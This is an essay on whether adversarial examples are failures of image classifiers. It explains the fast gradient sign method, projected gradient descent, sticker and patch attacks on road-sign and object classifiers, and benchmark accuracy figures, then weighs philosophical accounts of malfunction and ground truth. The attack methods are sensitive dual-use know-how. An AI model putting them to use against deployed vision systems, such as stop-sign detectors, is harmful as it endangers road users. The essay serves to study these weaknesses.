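# Are adversarial examples failures of reliability? Judging a classifier's errors against human perception and its training distribution

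## What is being judged: classifiers, training data and adversarial examples

A classifier assigns each input one label from a fixed list, such as the kind of animal in a photograph. An adversarial example is an input that someone has found or designed to make a classifier answer wrongly. The best-known examples are photographs changed so slightly that people hardly notice, yet the classifier gives them a different label, often with high confidence. Most of the research concerns images, though the guidelines on adversarial machine learning from NIST (2025), the US standards institute, also list attacks on speech recognition, video, text and malware detection. Nobody disputes that the effect exists, but it is much less settled whether the wrong label is a failure of the classifier and, if so, what kind.

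The term "adversarial example" dates from a 2013 paper on image-recognition networks. Ian Goodfellow, a co-author of the paper who coined the term, admits that the field has no standard definition. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (Goodfellow, 2018) uses the one he prefers, which first appeared in OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) and covers any input that an attacker has intentionally designed to cause a mistake. Under this definition, the change need not be small, and the attempt may fail, so a classifier can have an error rate on adversarial examples. Goodfellow also judges mistakes against correct behaviour rather than human perception, though usage differs on this point.

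### Training and testing

A computer stores an image as a list of numbers. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 numbers, three brightness values for each pixel. Modern image classifiers are mostly neural networks, which are built from neurons. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (Petersen and Zech, 2025) describes a neuron as a simple function that multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and applies a fixed function to the sum. A network connects many neurons in layers. The last layer produces a score for each label, and the classifier picks the label with the highest score. Most classifiers also rescale the scores so that they add up to 1, and a label's rescaled score is called the classifier's "confidence" in that label.

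The weights come from training. Engineers collect images, each paired with a label that usually comes from a person, and choose a loss, a number that is high when the network gives the correct label a low score. For each weight they compute the slope of the loss, which is how fast the loss rises as that weight increases. The list of all these slopes is the gradient. Training changes every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over the whole collection until the loss is low. The labeled images are the only information about pandas or stop signs that the procedure receives.

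The theory behind this assumes that the pairs are drawn independently from a probability distribution, called the training distribution. Nobody can write this distribution down for photographs. It is whatever mixture of cameras, subjects, websites and labelling habits produced the collection. Engineers hold back some pairs as a test set and measure the share that the trained classifier gets right. This share estimates the probability that the classifier will be right on another draw from the same distribution. With 10,000 test images and an accuracy of 95%, the estimate is good to within about half a percentage point.

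Images that the training distribution almost never produces contribute almost nothing to average accuracy, so a classifier can be wrong on all of them and still score 95%. The term "out of distribution" covers both inputs that are improbable under the training distribution and inputs that are impossible under it. Goodfellow points out that an attacker breaks both parts of the assumption that inputs are independent and come from the same distribution. The attacker's inputs come from a different distribution because the attacker can choose unusual ones. They are also not independent, since an attacker who finds one mistake can submit it every time, raising the error rate from 5% to 100% for the attacker's purposes. Unusual inputs can also occur without an attacker. When Goodfellow used a phone to photograph an apple in a mesh bag, a state-of-the-art vision model returned only the tag "material".

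### The gradient step

An attacker finds an adversarial example by adjusting an image while holding the classifier's weights fixed, whereas training adjusts the weights and holds the images fixed. In OpenAI's example, the attacker takes a picture of an airplane, works out which direction of change raises the probability of "cat", and pushes the picture a little in that direction. A perturbation budget, written ε, keeps the push small by limiting how much a test allows the image to change. Here, ε is the largest change allowed to any single pixel value.

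A one-step recipe comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, who named it the fast gradient sign method:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here x is the image, y its correct label, θ the network's weights and J the loss. The expression ∇ₓ J is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, one slope per pixel value. The sign function replaces each slope with its sign, +1 or −1, so every pixel value moves by exactly ε, up if that raises the loss and down otherwise.

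A linear score shows why such a step can have such a large effect. Suppose a classifier with two labels computes s = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ and labels an image "ship" when s is positive and "truck" otherwise. To change the label from "ship" to "truck", the attacker subtracts ε from each pixel value with a positive weight and adds ε to each one with a negative weight. Each change lowers the score by ε times the size of the weight. If the average size of a weight is m, the score falls by ε·m·n.

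If n = 3,072, m = 0.01 and ε = 8/255 (about 0.031 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1), changing one pixel value shifts the score by only about 0.0003. Changing all of them together shifts it by 0.96, enough to take a ship with a score of 0.5 down to −0.46. In a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, with weights of the same size, the shift would be about 47, with no larger change to any pixel value. Random noise of the same strength is nearly harmless because its effects on the score mostly cancel. The typical shift at n = 3,072 is around ε·m·√n, or 0.017.

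Goodfellow and colleagues tried the step on a linear classifier that tells handwritten 3s from 7s, and its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%. The budget was a quarter of the brightness range, which is large, but people can still read digits altered by that much. For a linear classifier, no other change within the budget does more damage than this step.

Deep networks are not linear, so a single step is only an approximation for them. A stronger search, projected gradient descent, takes many small steps and trims the accumulated change back to the budget after each one, as NIST describes. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) measured real networks around an input and found them more non-linear along the attack direction than along random ones. The arithmetic above therefore shows how tiny changes can add up, but it does not explain why trained networks are so vulnerable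 to them. An attacker does not need the network's weights. Changes computed on a substitute model the attacker has built often work on the original, and attackers who can only submit inputs and see the outputs typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, according to NIST.

The standard illustration is a photograph of a panda from the 2014 paper. GoogLeNet, a network trained on the ImageNet collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 categories, labelled the original "panda" with 58% confidence. After one gradient step with ε = 0.007, roughly the smallest brightness difference that an ordinary image file can store, it labelled the picture "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. Many discussions still open with the panda, including *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (Buckner, 2020), a philosopher's treatment of the subject. But the example shows only how one undefended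 network from 2014 responded to the weakest of the gradient attacks, so judging a present-day classifier requires error rates measured under stronger attacks.

### Clean and worst-case accuracy

Two measures of accuracy have become standard. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the classifier labels correctly. Worst-case accuracy, which papers call robust accuracy, is the share that it labels correctly and for which the testers found no change within the budget that causes an error.

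*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) provides the main public comparison. It allows changes of up to 8/255 per pixel value on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, and up to 4/255 on ImageNet. These limits are meant to be low enough that the true label stays the same. That assumption makes large-scale testing possible, because nobody can pay people to label every attack image, so testers copy the label of the original. Goodfellow calls the arrangement a toy game, useful for basic research, and warns that real attackers have no reason to stay within the limits. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (November 2026) still tests at 8/255.

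On RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard, whose newest entries date from 2024, an ordinarily trained network has a clean accuracy of 94.78% and a worst-case accuracy of 0.0%. The best defended network's clean accuracy is about one point lower, at 93.68%, but its worst-case accuracy is 73.71%. For about one test image in five, even this network classifies the original correctly but misclassifies some altered version.

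Measured worst-case accuracy can only fall as attacks improve. Computing the true worst case is infeasible for networks of this size, so Croce and colleagues run four attacks in sequence, each on the images the network still classifies correctly, and treat the final accuracy as an upper bound on the true figure. MeanSparse, a defended network on the leaderboard, scored 75.28% against these four attacks and 73.10% when testers adapted an attack to it.

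### Patches, stickers and meaningless images

Some adversarial examples use changes that people can plainly see. In *Adversarial Patch* (2017), Brown, Mané and colleagues limited the area of the image they changed, but not how much each pixel in that area could change. They optimised a small round picture to raise the average probability of "toaster" across many photographs, positions, sizes and rotations, then printed it as a sticker. A network labelled a photograph of a banana on a table "banana" with 97% confidence, but "toaster" with 99% confidence when the sticker lay beside the banana. *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017) used black and white stickers on a real stop sign to make a road-sign classifier give a wrong label chosen by the attackers. This worked in every laboratory image and in 84.8% of video frames from a moving vehicle.

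Other adversarial examples are not pictures of anything. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) started from random images, mutated them, and kept whichever ones raised a network's confidence in some label. Within 50 rounds they had static that a digit classifier labelled as particular digits with 99.99% confidence. A second method, which favours regular patterns, produced images that people could not recognise but that an ImageNet network labelled as familiar objects with similar confidence. Many of these contained a fragment of the object, such as red stitching on white for a baseball. Noise can fool a classifier even without a search. Goodfellow and colleagues fed 10,000 samples of pure noise to a digit classifier, and for 98.35% of them it gave some digit a probability above one half.

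These differences affect what we can fairly criticize a classifier for. A slightly altered image of a panda has an original, whose label is at least a candidate for the right answer. The sticker leaves the banana in place but adds a second object to the scene. No digit is the correct label for static, so a classifier that must name one cannot be right, and we can criticize only its confidence.

### Four verdicts

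People often imply a verdict on adversarial examples by the words they use to describe them. When NIST announced its guidelines, it said that adversaries can attack AI systems "to make them malfunction", but it did not argue for the term "malfunction".

- *Malfunction.* The classifier fails to do what it is supposed to do, in conditions in which it is supposed to do it.
- *Reliability gap.* The classifier does the intended task, but it is wrong more often on some relevant inputs than its measured accuracy suggests.
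- *Task mismatch.* The classifier computes what its training rewarded, and that differs from the task people had in mind. Goodfellow compares Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do arithmetic and was in fact reading the questioner's body language.
- *No failure.* The label is defensible for the input as it now stands, or the input is one for which the classifier was never answerable.

In the toaster sticker case, the remedy depends on what kind of failure occurred, if any. If the label is a malfunction, the supplier owes the user a repair. If it is a reliability gap, the supplier can retrain the network on pictures that include stickers, or the user can keep it out of places where strangers can put stickers up. If it is a task mismatch, the remedy is to redefine the task. Brown and colleagues suspect that the attack works because training accepts only one label per picture, however many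 objects the picture contains. They expect that a system which labels each object separately would report a toaster without changing the banana's label. If there is no failure, the remedy is to change the test that counted an error.

A wrong verdict can do harm, because retraining a network to resist attacks can lower its accuracy on clean images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 186 defended networks with ordinary ones. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the defended networks had on average 7.6 points less clean accuracy than ordinary networks of the same or a similar design, and 12 points less than the best ordinary network, which reaches 99.5%. If all errors are equally bad, Goodfellow proposes choosing a network by the share of inputs that one expects to be attacks. By that rule, the best defended network on the leaderboard becomes the better choice once attacks exceed about 7% of inputs, assuming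 that the 99.5% network gets every attacked image wrong. That share is plausible for a face-recognition gate but not for a photo album.

To reach a verdict, one has to settle the following questions, roughly in this order, since the later ones lean on the earlier.

1. What is the classifier for, and what would count as a malfunction?
2. What is the right answer for the altered input?
3. What do people see in the same input, when the comparison with the machine is fair?
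4. Which inputs does the standard of correctness cover?
5. What did the network learn from its training data?
6. Could its label be right about something other than what people asked?
7. Do rare and strange errors make a classifier less reliable?
8. What do safety engineers, security specialists and courts need from the verdict?

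## Say what the classifier is for, and what would count as a malfunction

In *Malfunctioning Artifacts*, Toyoshima and Jansen say that an artefact malfunctions if it has some function and does not perform it in the way it is supposed to, a characterisation they intend to be neutral between theories. A function in this sense differs from what a thing happens to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science* gives the example of a phone app that filters out calls from call centres and one day starts to block the owner's contacts. If the app's function were whatever its physical make-up causes it to do, blocking those contacts would be a new function, not a malfunction.

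Likewise, a network that labels a panda "gibbon" has carried out exactly the multiplications and additions its weights define, so calling the label a malfunction requires a standard from outside the arithmetic. That standard could come from the designer's intention, a written specification, the training objective or the accepted practice of users.

### Where a classifier's function could come from

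Manganini's *Bias and Miscomputation* describes the prevailing view that an artefact's function is what its designer intended it to do. Saul Kripke held that a machine's physical properties alone don't settle whether it has malfunctioned, since its designer might even have wanted the wires to melt. Manganini applies the point to phones that manufacturers build to fail early so that owners will replace them. By this standard, the failing phone works properly. On the same view, a classifier's developer can claim after an attack that the network was meant only for ordinary photographs, and nobody can show otherwise unless someone recorded the intended use beforehand.

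Manganini also discusses Hurshman's argument that designers' intentions cannot give opaque learned systems their functions, because the designers lack the right beliefs about how the systems work. Hurshman instead derives a system's function from how people train, validate and deploy it, which he treats as a kind of selection analogous to evolution. Manganini replies that not every learned system is opaque. If Hurshman is right, the selection history of most image networks suggests a modest function, because people kept them for their scores on ordinary test photographs and not for resistance to attack.

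A written specification gives a firmer standard. One influential approach in the philosophy of computing describes a computer system at several levels of abstraction, of which the Stanford Encyclopedia lists six: intention, specification, algorithm, program, machine code and execution. Each level sets the standard of correctness for the level below it, and a system malfunctions when it departs from its specification. Manganini's example is a pair of traffic lights at a crossing, with the rule that at least one of them must always be red. Engineers can check every state of the system against that rule. Nobody can write a similar rule, in terms of pixel values, for "this picture shows a stop sign", which is why engineers train a network instead. They can still specify the results they require, such as finding 99% of stop signs within 50 metres in daylight, but that specification leaves open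 which 1% the network may miss.

The training objective seems the most exact standard available because it is a formula. In January 2016, Google Translate began translating "Russia" from Ukrainian into Russian as "Mordor", a name some Ukrainians used for Russia after the annexation of Crimea. In *Miscomputation in software* (Petricek, 2017), imaginary pupils argue about whether this was an error. One says that nothing went wrong, because the program followed the specification of its learning algorithm. Another answers that the real specification must have been to translate accurately, and the first replies that this is a marketing slogan.

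For classifiers, the second pupil has the better case. The training loss is an average over the collected images, so it can be low even if the classifier gets some of them wrong, and it doesn't include new images. It can show whether training succeeded, but not whether the label on a new picture is a malfunction. Nobody wants a low loss for its own sake, either. The first pupil is right, however, that "translate accurately" is too vague to test. A third pupil adds that people discover what their specification lacks only when something surprises them. Before 2013, few people would have thought to require that an image classifier keep its answer when someone shifts every pixel value by 8/255.

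Users can also change what a thing is for. Buda, Manganini and Primiero (2025), in *A Philosophical Framework for Data-Driven Miscomputations*, compare two unplanned uses of Microsoft software from 2000. Tatsuo Horiuchi, a Japanese pensioner, began painting pictures with Excel's line and fill tools, and Excel's developers later promoted the technique and improved the tools. Onel de Guzman, a student in Manila, wrote the ILOVEYOU virus, and Microsoft later blocked downloaded macros (small programs inside documents) by default. The specification neither included nor excluded either use until people had seen the results. Manganini concludes that a system is correct when the requirements of everyone who uses it, including designers, policymakers and end users, converge.

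That account explains how a photo-tagging network acquires a more serious function once people rely on it to screen uploads, even if its documentation stays the same. It works less well for attacks, because an attacker is also a user but wants the wrong label. Users' requirements then conflict, and someone has to decide whose requirements count.

### Dysfunction, misfunction and identical copies

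*On malfunctioning software* (Floridi, Fresco and Primiero, 2014) separates two kinds of malfunction. In a dysfunction, an artefact does less than it should. A starter motor with a few missing teeth, for example, usually starts the car but fails more often than other motors of its type. In a misfunction, an artefact does its job but also has an unwanted effect, as when a camera takes good pictures but overheats and may burn the photographer.

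By their definition, a copy of a type dysfunctions if and only if it is less reliable or less effective at its function than one can justifiably expect of copies of that type. A cheap dart gun that often misses is not dysfunctional if others of its type miss as often. Dysfunction depends more on capacity than on any single result, so an anti-aircraft missile that misses its target may still be sound, but it is dysfunctional if it cannot hit a target it was built for.

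Misfunction can affect a whole type, on three conditions:

1. Using copies of the type typically produces some side effect.
2. The side effect gives people a reason not to use them.
3. Comparable types with the same function, which need only be possible in principle, do not have the side effect.

People do not call a petrol car defective for polluting, because that judgement requires a comparable alternative that pollutes less. Floridi and colleagues expect this to change as clean cars become available at similar cost.

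From these definitions they argue that a copy of a program cannot malfunction. All copies inherit one design, so on sound hardware they behave alike and are equally reliable. Suppose a programmer means to multiply two numbers, x∗y, but writes x+y. Every copy adds correctly, so the error is the programmer's. In 2008 an update to the online game EVE Online used a file named boot.ini, the name of a file Windows needed to start, and several thousand computers would not start. No normal copy of the update existed for comparison, so by this argument no copy misfunctioned. A type of software can misfunction, but only in comparison with another program under the same "supertype", a more abstract specification that covers both. If one word processor restarts whenever a user mixes two scripts in a certain way and a rival does not, the first misfunctions.

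The argument about copies applies well to a trained classifier. Two cars whose classifiers have the same weights will give the same wrong label to the same altered picture, and neither car is defective compared with the other. If one car had a scratched lens, it would be defective compared with the other and would need a repair, whereas a defect in the type calls for a recall.

The wrong label may still be a malfunction of some kind. Floridi and colleagues allow that if every camera of one make failed to take pictures, that make could be called dysfunctional compared with cameras in general. Networks can be compared in the same way. The best defended networks on RobustBench show that much of the weakness is avoidable, though it is debatable whether they are comparable alternatives, since they lose some accuracy on unaltered images. "Dysfunction" is also a better word here than "misfunction",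 because a wrong label is a failure of labelling itself. "Misfunction" fits only if the classifier's function is to label ordinary photographs and strangers' ability to steer its labels counts as a side effect.

de Haas and Houkes (2025), in *Can't Software Malfunction?*, attack the argument at its base. They find two assumptions in it: that engineers have complete control over what a machine does through their software, and that software is a self-contained unit. Neither holds in current practice. No technique reliably finds every fault in a large program, and running one involves many other people and systems, so performance can vary, often for the worse, without any hardware failure or design error. Learned classifiers strengthen their case, since no engineer chooses the weights one by one. Buda and colleagues agree about the assumptions but doubt that the reply lifts the burden from engineers.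 In the case of EVE Online, they observe, it ends up blaming the engineers of Windows for not refusing to delete the file.

### Baker's conditions

The philosopher Lynne Rudder Baker proposed conditions for single events, which makes them easier to apply to a single wrong label. According to Baker (2009), in *The Metaphysics of Malfunction*, an event is a malfunction of an artefact if and only if both of the following hold:

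1. The event is a failure of the artefact to perform its intended function, and it is physically possible to perform that function.
2. The event occurs when a competent operator tries to use the artefact for that function, under the conditions its makers designed it for.

Each clause rules out some failures as malfunctions. A perpetual motion machine that stops and an amulet that fails to harm its owner's enemies have not malfunctioned, because nothing could do what their makers intended. A computer that does nothing useful for a two-year-old has not malfunctioned either, because it lacks a competent operator, and the same goes for a car that won't run on an empty tank, because no one designed it to run without fuel.

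Baker counts defective design as a source of malfunction, along with badly chosen materials, defective materials and damage. Baker's example of defective design is the Ford Pinto, whose fuel tank exploded on impact. Floridi and colleagues disagree with Baker here. By Baker's conditions, if the program that adds was meant to multiply, each wrong result is a malfunction, however many identical copies make the same error. Baker's approach is more useful for judging a classifier's error because it compares the event with the intended function rather than with other copies. Floridi and colleagues add guidance on where to look for the fault.

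It is usually physically possible to classify an adversarial example correctly. The network labelled the original panda correctly, and people easily recognize the altered one as a panda. But no classifier can be right about every conceivable image, so if that were its function, it would be impossible to perform, like the amulet's.

The operator clause causes more difficulty. Researchers who run a gradient attack on their own network are trying to make it fail, and they already know what the picture shows. Taken literally, Baker's conditions therefore exclude most published adversarial examples, even though the same picture could produce a malfunction if it reached a user who wanted to know what animal it showed. This oddity disappears if we distinguish having a malfunction from malfunctioning, as Toyoshima and Jansen do, following Jansen's earlier work. A car with a fuel-soaked ignition plug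 *has a malfunction* even while parked, because it would not start if someone tried, but it *is malfunctioning* only when someone turns the key. Similarly, a laboratory attack can show that a network has a malfunction before anyone has relied on a wrong label.

This holds only if altered images are among the situations that the network's function covers. Toyoshima and Jansen mention a car chained to a massive piece of concrete. The car can't drive, but it isn't malfunctioning, because no car has the function of driving while chained to concrete. Much of the dispute about adversarial examples is over whether an attack is more like the concrete or like rain, which every car should cope with. An attack seems like rain because people hardly notice the change to the image, but it seems more like the concrete when an attacker has searched through thousands of possible changes for the one that does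 most damage. Baker's conditions can't settle which comparison is right, because they take the design conditions as given.

### A model without a specification of its own

Buda and colleagues apply the levels of abstraction to machine learning and find one missing. Someone specifies what a conventional program should do before anyone writes it. A learned model gets its function from running a training program on a set of examples, so they argue that the model has no functional specification level. They therefore judge three things together as one system: the training sample, the training engine (the program that does the training) and the learned model. They sort its errors into three classes:

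- *Errors of design* lie in the sample or the engine. Settings or data may be inconsistent, like a loss function that does not suit the network's last layer, or incomplete, like a missing setting.
- *Errors of prediction* are mismatches between the model's label and the true one.
- *Errors of justification* are undesirable reasons for a label, even a correct one. A classifier that told wolves from dogs had learned to look at the background, because the wolves in its training pictures often stood in snow.

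They place adversarial examples under prediction and describe them as a prime example of "strange" errors, which nobody can foresee in any detail. Adversarial examples include images that fool a network even though nobody designed them to.

Buda and colleagues also hold that errors of prediction are inevitable, but their two reasons do little to excuse the error on the altered panda image. The first is the no-free-lunch theorem, which states that all learning algorithms perform equally well on new inputs when averaged over all possible datasets. Most of those datasets, unlike photographs of animals, have no pattern to learn. The second reason is noise. They write the true label as Y = F(X) + ε, where F(X) is the part that the input X determines and ε stands for unobservable influences. Even a perfect classifier errs because of ε, for instance when a blurred photograph could show either of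 two animals. The altered panda image is not blurred, and the error on it comes from the difference between F and the approximation of F that the network learned. Better training may reduce that error.

Prediction errors also overlap with the other classes, so calling the wrong label an error of prediction doesn't identify its cause. If the engineers could have included altered images in the sample and did not, the sample was incomplete, which is an error of design under the same scheme. If the network recognised the original panda by a pattern that no one would accept as a reason, there was an error of justification before anyone altered the image.

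A classifier can malfunction even without a specification, because somebody collected the sample and ran the engine for a purpose, and that purpose applies to the system as a whole. The weights alone perhaps cannot malfunction, since they are a long list of numbers and no document states what they should achieve. Buda and colleagues accordingly define malfunctions of learned systems at the level of the whole system. An *implementation miscomputation* occurs when any part of the system badly implements the designer's intentions, or, where accuracy is concerned, when it fails to match the facts. An *instruction miscomputation* occurs when the output conflicts with what the user asked for or knows. When they asked an image generator for a person holding a knife, it produced cartoon figures with wooden spoons, which was a miscomputation of both kinds.

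This makes miscomputation a broad category. If every wrong label is a bad implementation of the designer's intentions, then each of the 5% of errors that everyone expected from a 95% classifier is a miscomputation, and we can no longer use the word to distinguish a malfunction from ordinary imperfection. Buda and colleagues mention a remedy, which is to measure how far the system's outputs as a whole lie from a reference distribution, and to speak of miscomputation only beyond some threshold. This threshold applies to a rate of errors, and someone has to choose it, which in practice means writing the missing specification.

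For conventional software they propose a narrower notion. A *pragmatic miscomputation* occurs when a system allows an unplanned use that its specification explicitly forbids. Uses that nobody foresaw do not count, since they may turn out to be valuable, as painting in Excel did. This definition fits the ILOVEYOU virus once the rules had changed, but it gives strange results for a classifier. A successful attack with altered images is a miscomputation only if the terms of use forbid such images, so a developer could remove the malfunction by deleting that rule. It is better to specify resistance to attack as a requirement on the system than to infer it from a list of prohibited uses.

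### A stop-sign detector under four specifications

In this invented example, a detector in a car labels each camera picture "stop sign" or "no stop sign". It labeled 99% of its test pictures correctly. Someone then puts black and white stickers on a real stop sign, much as in the 2017 road-sign experiment. Any driver can still read the sign, but the detector outputs "no stop sign" and the car drives on. Later tests show that it misses eight in ten signs with stickers of this kind. These facts stay the same throughout, and only the specification changes.

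An error is part of a malfunction if the specification sets a requirement for the conditions in which the error occurred and the detector falls short of it. If the specification covers the picture but sets only an overall rate, and the detector still meets it, there is a reliability gap instead.

Suppose the specification is that the detector must match the labels 99% of the time on data like its training data. If one training picture in 10,000 shows a sign with such stickers, a detector that missed them all would lose only 0.01 percentage points of accuracy. It can still meet the specification, and then there is no failure. A buyer who wanted the car to stop at stop signs can reasonably object, but the complaint is about a task mismatch, because the detector does what its training rewarded rather than what the buyer needed.

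Suppose a detector is meant to give the same label a driver would for 99% of the signs on the road. If stickers on a stop sign make the detector label it as something else, the label is wrong, because a driver would still say "stop sign", and the sign is one the detector is meant to handle. If such stickers are rare, the detector's overall accuracy is still 99%. This is a reliability gap, because the measured accuracy doesn't reveal that the detector mislabels most signs with these stickers.

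**Detect 99% of real stop signs.** Now the right answer depends on what the highway authority put up, not on what anyone sees. The error on the stickered sign is still a reliability gap, but this standard and the driver's disagree on other cases. Labelling a prankster's convincing fake "stop sign" is right by the driver's standard but wrong by this one. The same is true of answering "no stop sign" when snow completely covers a real sign, though that error would not be a malfunction on Baker's conditions, since no camera could have seen the sign.

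**The detector must find 99% of real stop signs, and 95% of those with stickers on up to a tenth of their surface.** If the stickers stay within that limit, the detector is malfunctioning, because it finds only 20% of the signs instead of 95%. Baker's conditions also hold. The car's owner is using the detector competently, it was designed to handle stickers, and drivers can read the sign, which suggests that the task is possible. The fault is in the type, so every car with these weights needs the new version. The limit on the stickers is essential, because a promise to detect stop signs under any attack would be as empty as the amulet's, since an attacker can remove the sign.

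| Specification | What fixes the right answer | Verdict on the stickered sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match labels on data like the training data | The people who labelled the pictures | No failure, or task mismatch if the buyer needed more | Write a different specification |
| Say what a driver would say | Drivers | Reliability gap | Measure and report errors on stickered signs, then retrain |
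| Detect real stop signs | The highway authority | Reliability gap | The same |
| Detect them under a stated attack | The highway authority | Malfunction | Recall and replace the network |

Classifiers often have no written specification, so we have to infer one from what the developer told people and what they reasonably rely on. If developers publish a research network with only a benchmark score, they have promised little more than that it will match labels on similar data, and it is fair to say that its adversarial errors are not failures. A supplier who sells the same network to car makers as a stop-sign detector cannot use that standard, because the buyers are paying for a device that finds real signs on real roads, where some signs have stickers on them. The supplier must at least tell them how often the detector misses such signs. Whether it must also resist deliberate attacks depends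 on what the supplier and buyer agreed, or should have agreed.

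## Decide what the right answer is for the altered input

Under the four stop-sign specifications, the right answer depended on the people who labelled the pictures, on drivers or on the highway authority. An attack on an image file adds a difficulty because nobody has labelled the altered image. Testers assume that the original label still applies, and it usually does. But sometimes the change that alters the classifier's answer also changes what people see, and then the new answer may be the better one.

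### Human judgement as evidence and as the standard

On one view, a classifier is wrong when its label differs from the one people would give. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, take this view of handwritten digits. They assume a "labeling oracle" that gives every possible image its true label, or puts it in a garbage class if it has none. For digits, human readers are the oracle.

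Goodfellow takes the other view and measures mistakes against "some absolute standard of correct behavior". Human labellers may be the best approximation to that standard in object recognition, but they do not define it, since people also make mistakes and fall for optical illusions. For example, two lines of equal length can look unequal if one ends in arrowheads and the other in forks. A program that measures the lines and reports that they are equal is right, even though almost everyone sees them as unequal. Goodfellow hopes for machines that are harder to fool than people, which would be impossible by definition if human perception defined the right answer.

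Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) add two arguments for this view in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*. First, defining a mistake as a departure from human judgement would make adversarial examples for humans impossible by definition, but whether they can be made is a question for experiment. Second, whether a number is prime has an objectively correct answer, which people in a hurry are probably not good at guessing. Many would say that 91 is prime, but it is 7 × 13, so a classifier should label it as not prime.

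They admit that photographs are harder. An image with altered pixels probably no longer matches a photograph of any real scene, and the real class of an object that doesn't exist is unclear. In their experiments, they therefore assume that small changes don't affect the true class, and count a label as a mistake if it differs from the one people gave the clean image. In practice, both views usually lead to the same test. The two views lead to different verdicts when people are wrong or when the original label no longer fits.

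Neither view suits every category. Which one applies depends on whether everyone could look carefully, in good conditions, agree on a label and still be wrong. They could be wrong about "poisonous mushroom", as a laboratory test could show. They could also be wrong about "malignant tumour", "prime" or, in the board game Go, "won position", which is determined by the rules. For these categories, human judgement is only evidence of the right label. If the category is "a comment that its readers find insulting", the readers' reactions determine the right label. Many picture categories mix the two. Whether a photograph shows a cat depends on what was in front of the camera, which people nearly always recognise, but whether a cartoon shows a cat depends only on what viewers take it to show.

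Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, give this distinction a statistical form. They treat labelling as measurement:

Y_ijt = μ_j + ε_ijt

Here Y_ijt is the label that person i gives to item j on occasion t, μ_j is the item's true label, and ε_ijt is the error. They split the error into parts due to the item's difficulty, the person's lasting tendencies, and passing lapses such as tiredness. For tasks like detecting hate speech, they let the true label vary from person to person, so two people can disagree without either being mistaken. If there is one shared truth, asking more people averages out their lapses and individual biases, but not a mistake that the item causes all of them to make. An altered picture that deceives every viewer would be an extreme case of such an item, provided there is some fact for the viewers to be wrong about.

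### How a label becomes "ground truth"

In machine learning, "ground truth" usually means the labels in a dataset that engineers treat as correct. Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026) argue, in the position paper *Every Ground Truth is a Human Construction, not an Objective Truth*, that people make these labels through a series of choices, each of which could have gone differently. They find such choices in four kinds of source:

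- *Direct measurement.* A catalogue of Mars craters counted a crater as "fresh" only if one image showed the spot without it and a later image showed it. Some craters that really were fresh probably ended up as "not fresh" because no earlier image existed.
- *Expert interpretation.* A widely used mushroom dataset has two labels, "edible" and "poisonous". Its makers put mushrooms of unknown edibility under "poisonous" and kept no record of which ones they were.
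- *Agreement in a crowd.* About 49,000 workers from 167 countries checked the ImageNet photographs, confirming or denying that each one showed a given thing. A photograph went in if enough of them agreed.
- *Synthetic data.* Researchers have inserted artificial cancer nodules into real lung scans, so that they know where the nodules are.

The right answer also depends on the choice of categories. One classifier sorted the surface of Mars into 14 types of terrain with 74% accuracy. When its developers regrouped the same pixels into five types, a new classifier reached 92%. Högberg and colleagues say that neither set of labels is right until somebody says what the map is for, such as choosing a landing site for a rover. They conclude that a model's reliability is "situated", meaning it holds only in a particular context.

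These examples support a narrower claim than the one in the paper's title. Dividing Mars into five types of terrain rather than 14 is a convention, but whether a mushroom is poisonous is not. The lost record matters only because some of the mushrooms labelled "poisonous" may be harmless. The examples do show that the label in the file can differ from the fact, so a classifier that contradicts the file is not necessarily wrong.

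Attack tests also require choosing how far from the original image to extend its label. According to Goodfellow, the perturbation budget should ideally be as large as possible without changing the class, so that the test covers more images. Its purpose is not to keep changes invisible, as people often think. The usual budget limits the largest change to any one pixel value because this makes it hard to erase a pen stroke or draw a new one. When Goodfellow compared handwritten digits other than 1s by this measure, the closest pair from different classes was a 4 and a 9, which were 0.76 apart on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. Heavy random noise over a whole image counted as only 0.3. By three other common measures, the noise was a bigger change than turning one digit into another. For malware, the equivalent of staying within the budget is to alter the code without altering its function, which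 one can check by running the program.

### Three definitions of a successful attack

In *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018) noted that researchers were using three definitions of a successful attack. Let x be the original input, x′ the altered input, h the classifier, and c the function that gives the true label. The definitions differ in what they compare with h(x′), the classifier's answer to the altered input.

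| Definition | The attack succeeds if | What the classifier has failed to do |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction change | h(x′) ≠ h(x) | Keep its answer |
| Corrupted instance | h(x′) ≠ c(x) | Recover the true label of the original |
| Error region | h(x′) ≠ c(x′) | Give the true label of the altered input |

The corrupted-instance and error-region definitions agree if altering the input leaves its true label unchanged, so that c(x′) = c(x). Diochnos and colleagues call this assumption "truth proximity". If the classifier also labelled the original input correctly, the prediction-change definition agrees with them too.

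When truth proximity fails, the definitions can disagree about whether an attack has succeeded. Suppose the true label is 1 when x ≥ 0 and 0 otherwise, and the classifier is perfect, so h and c are the same function. An attacker moves x = 2 to x′ = −0.5, which changes the classifier's answer from 1 to 0. The attack succeeds by the prediction-change definition because the answer changed, and by the corrupted-instance definition because the new answer differs from the original input's true label, 1. By the error-region definition the attack fails, because the true label of −0.5 is 0 and the classifier labels the altered input correctly.

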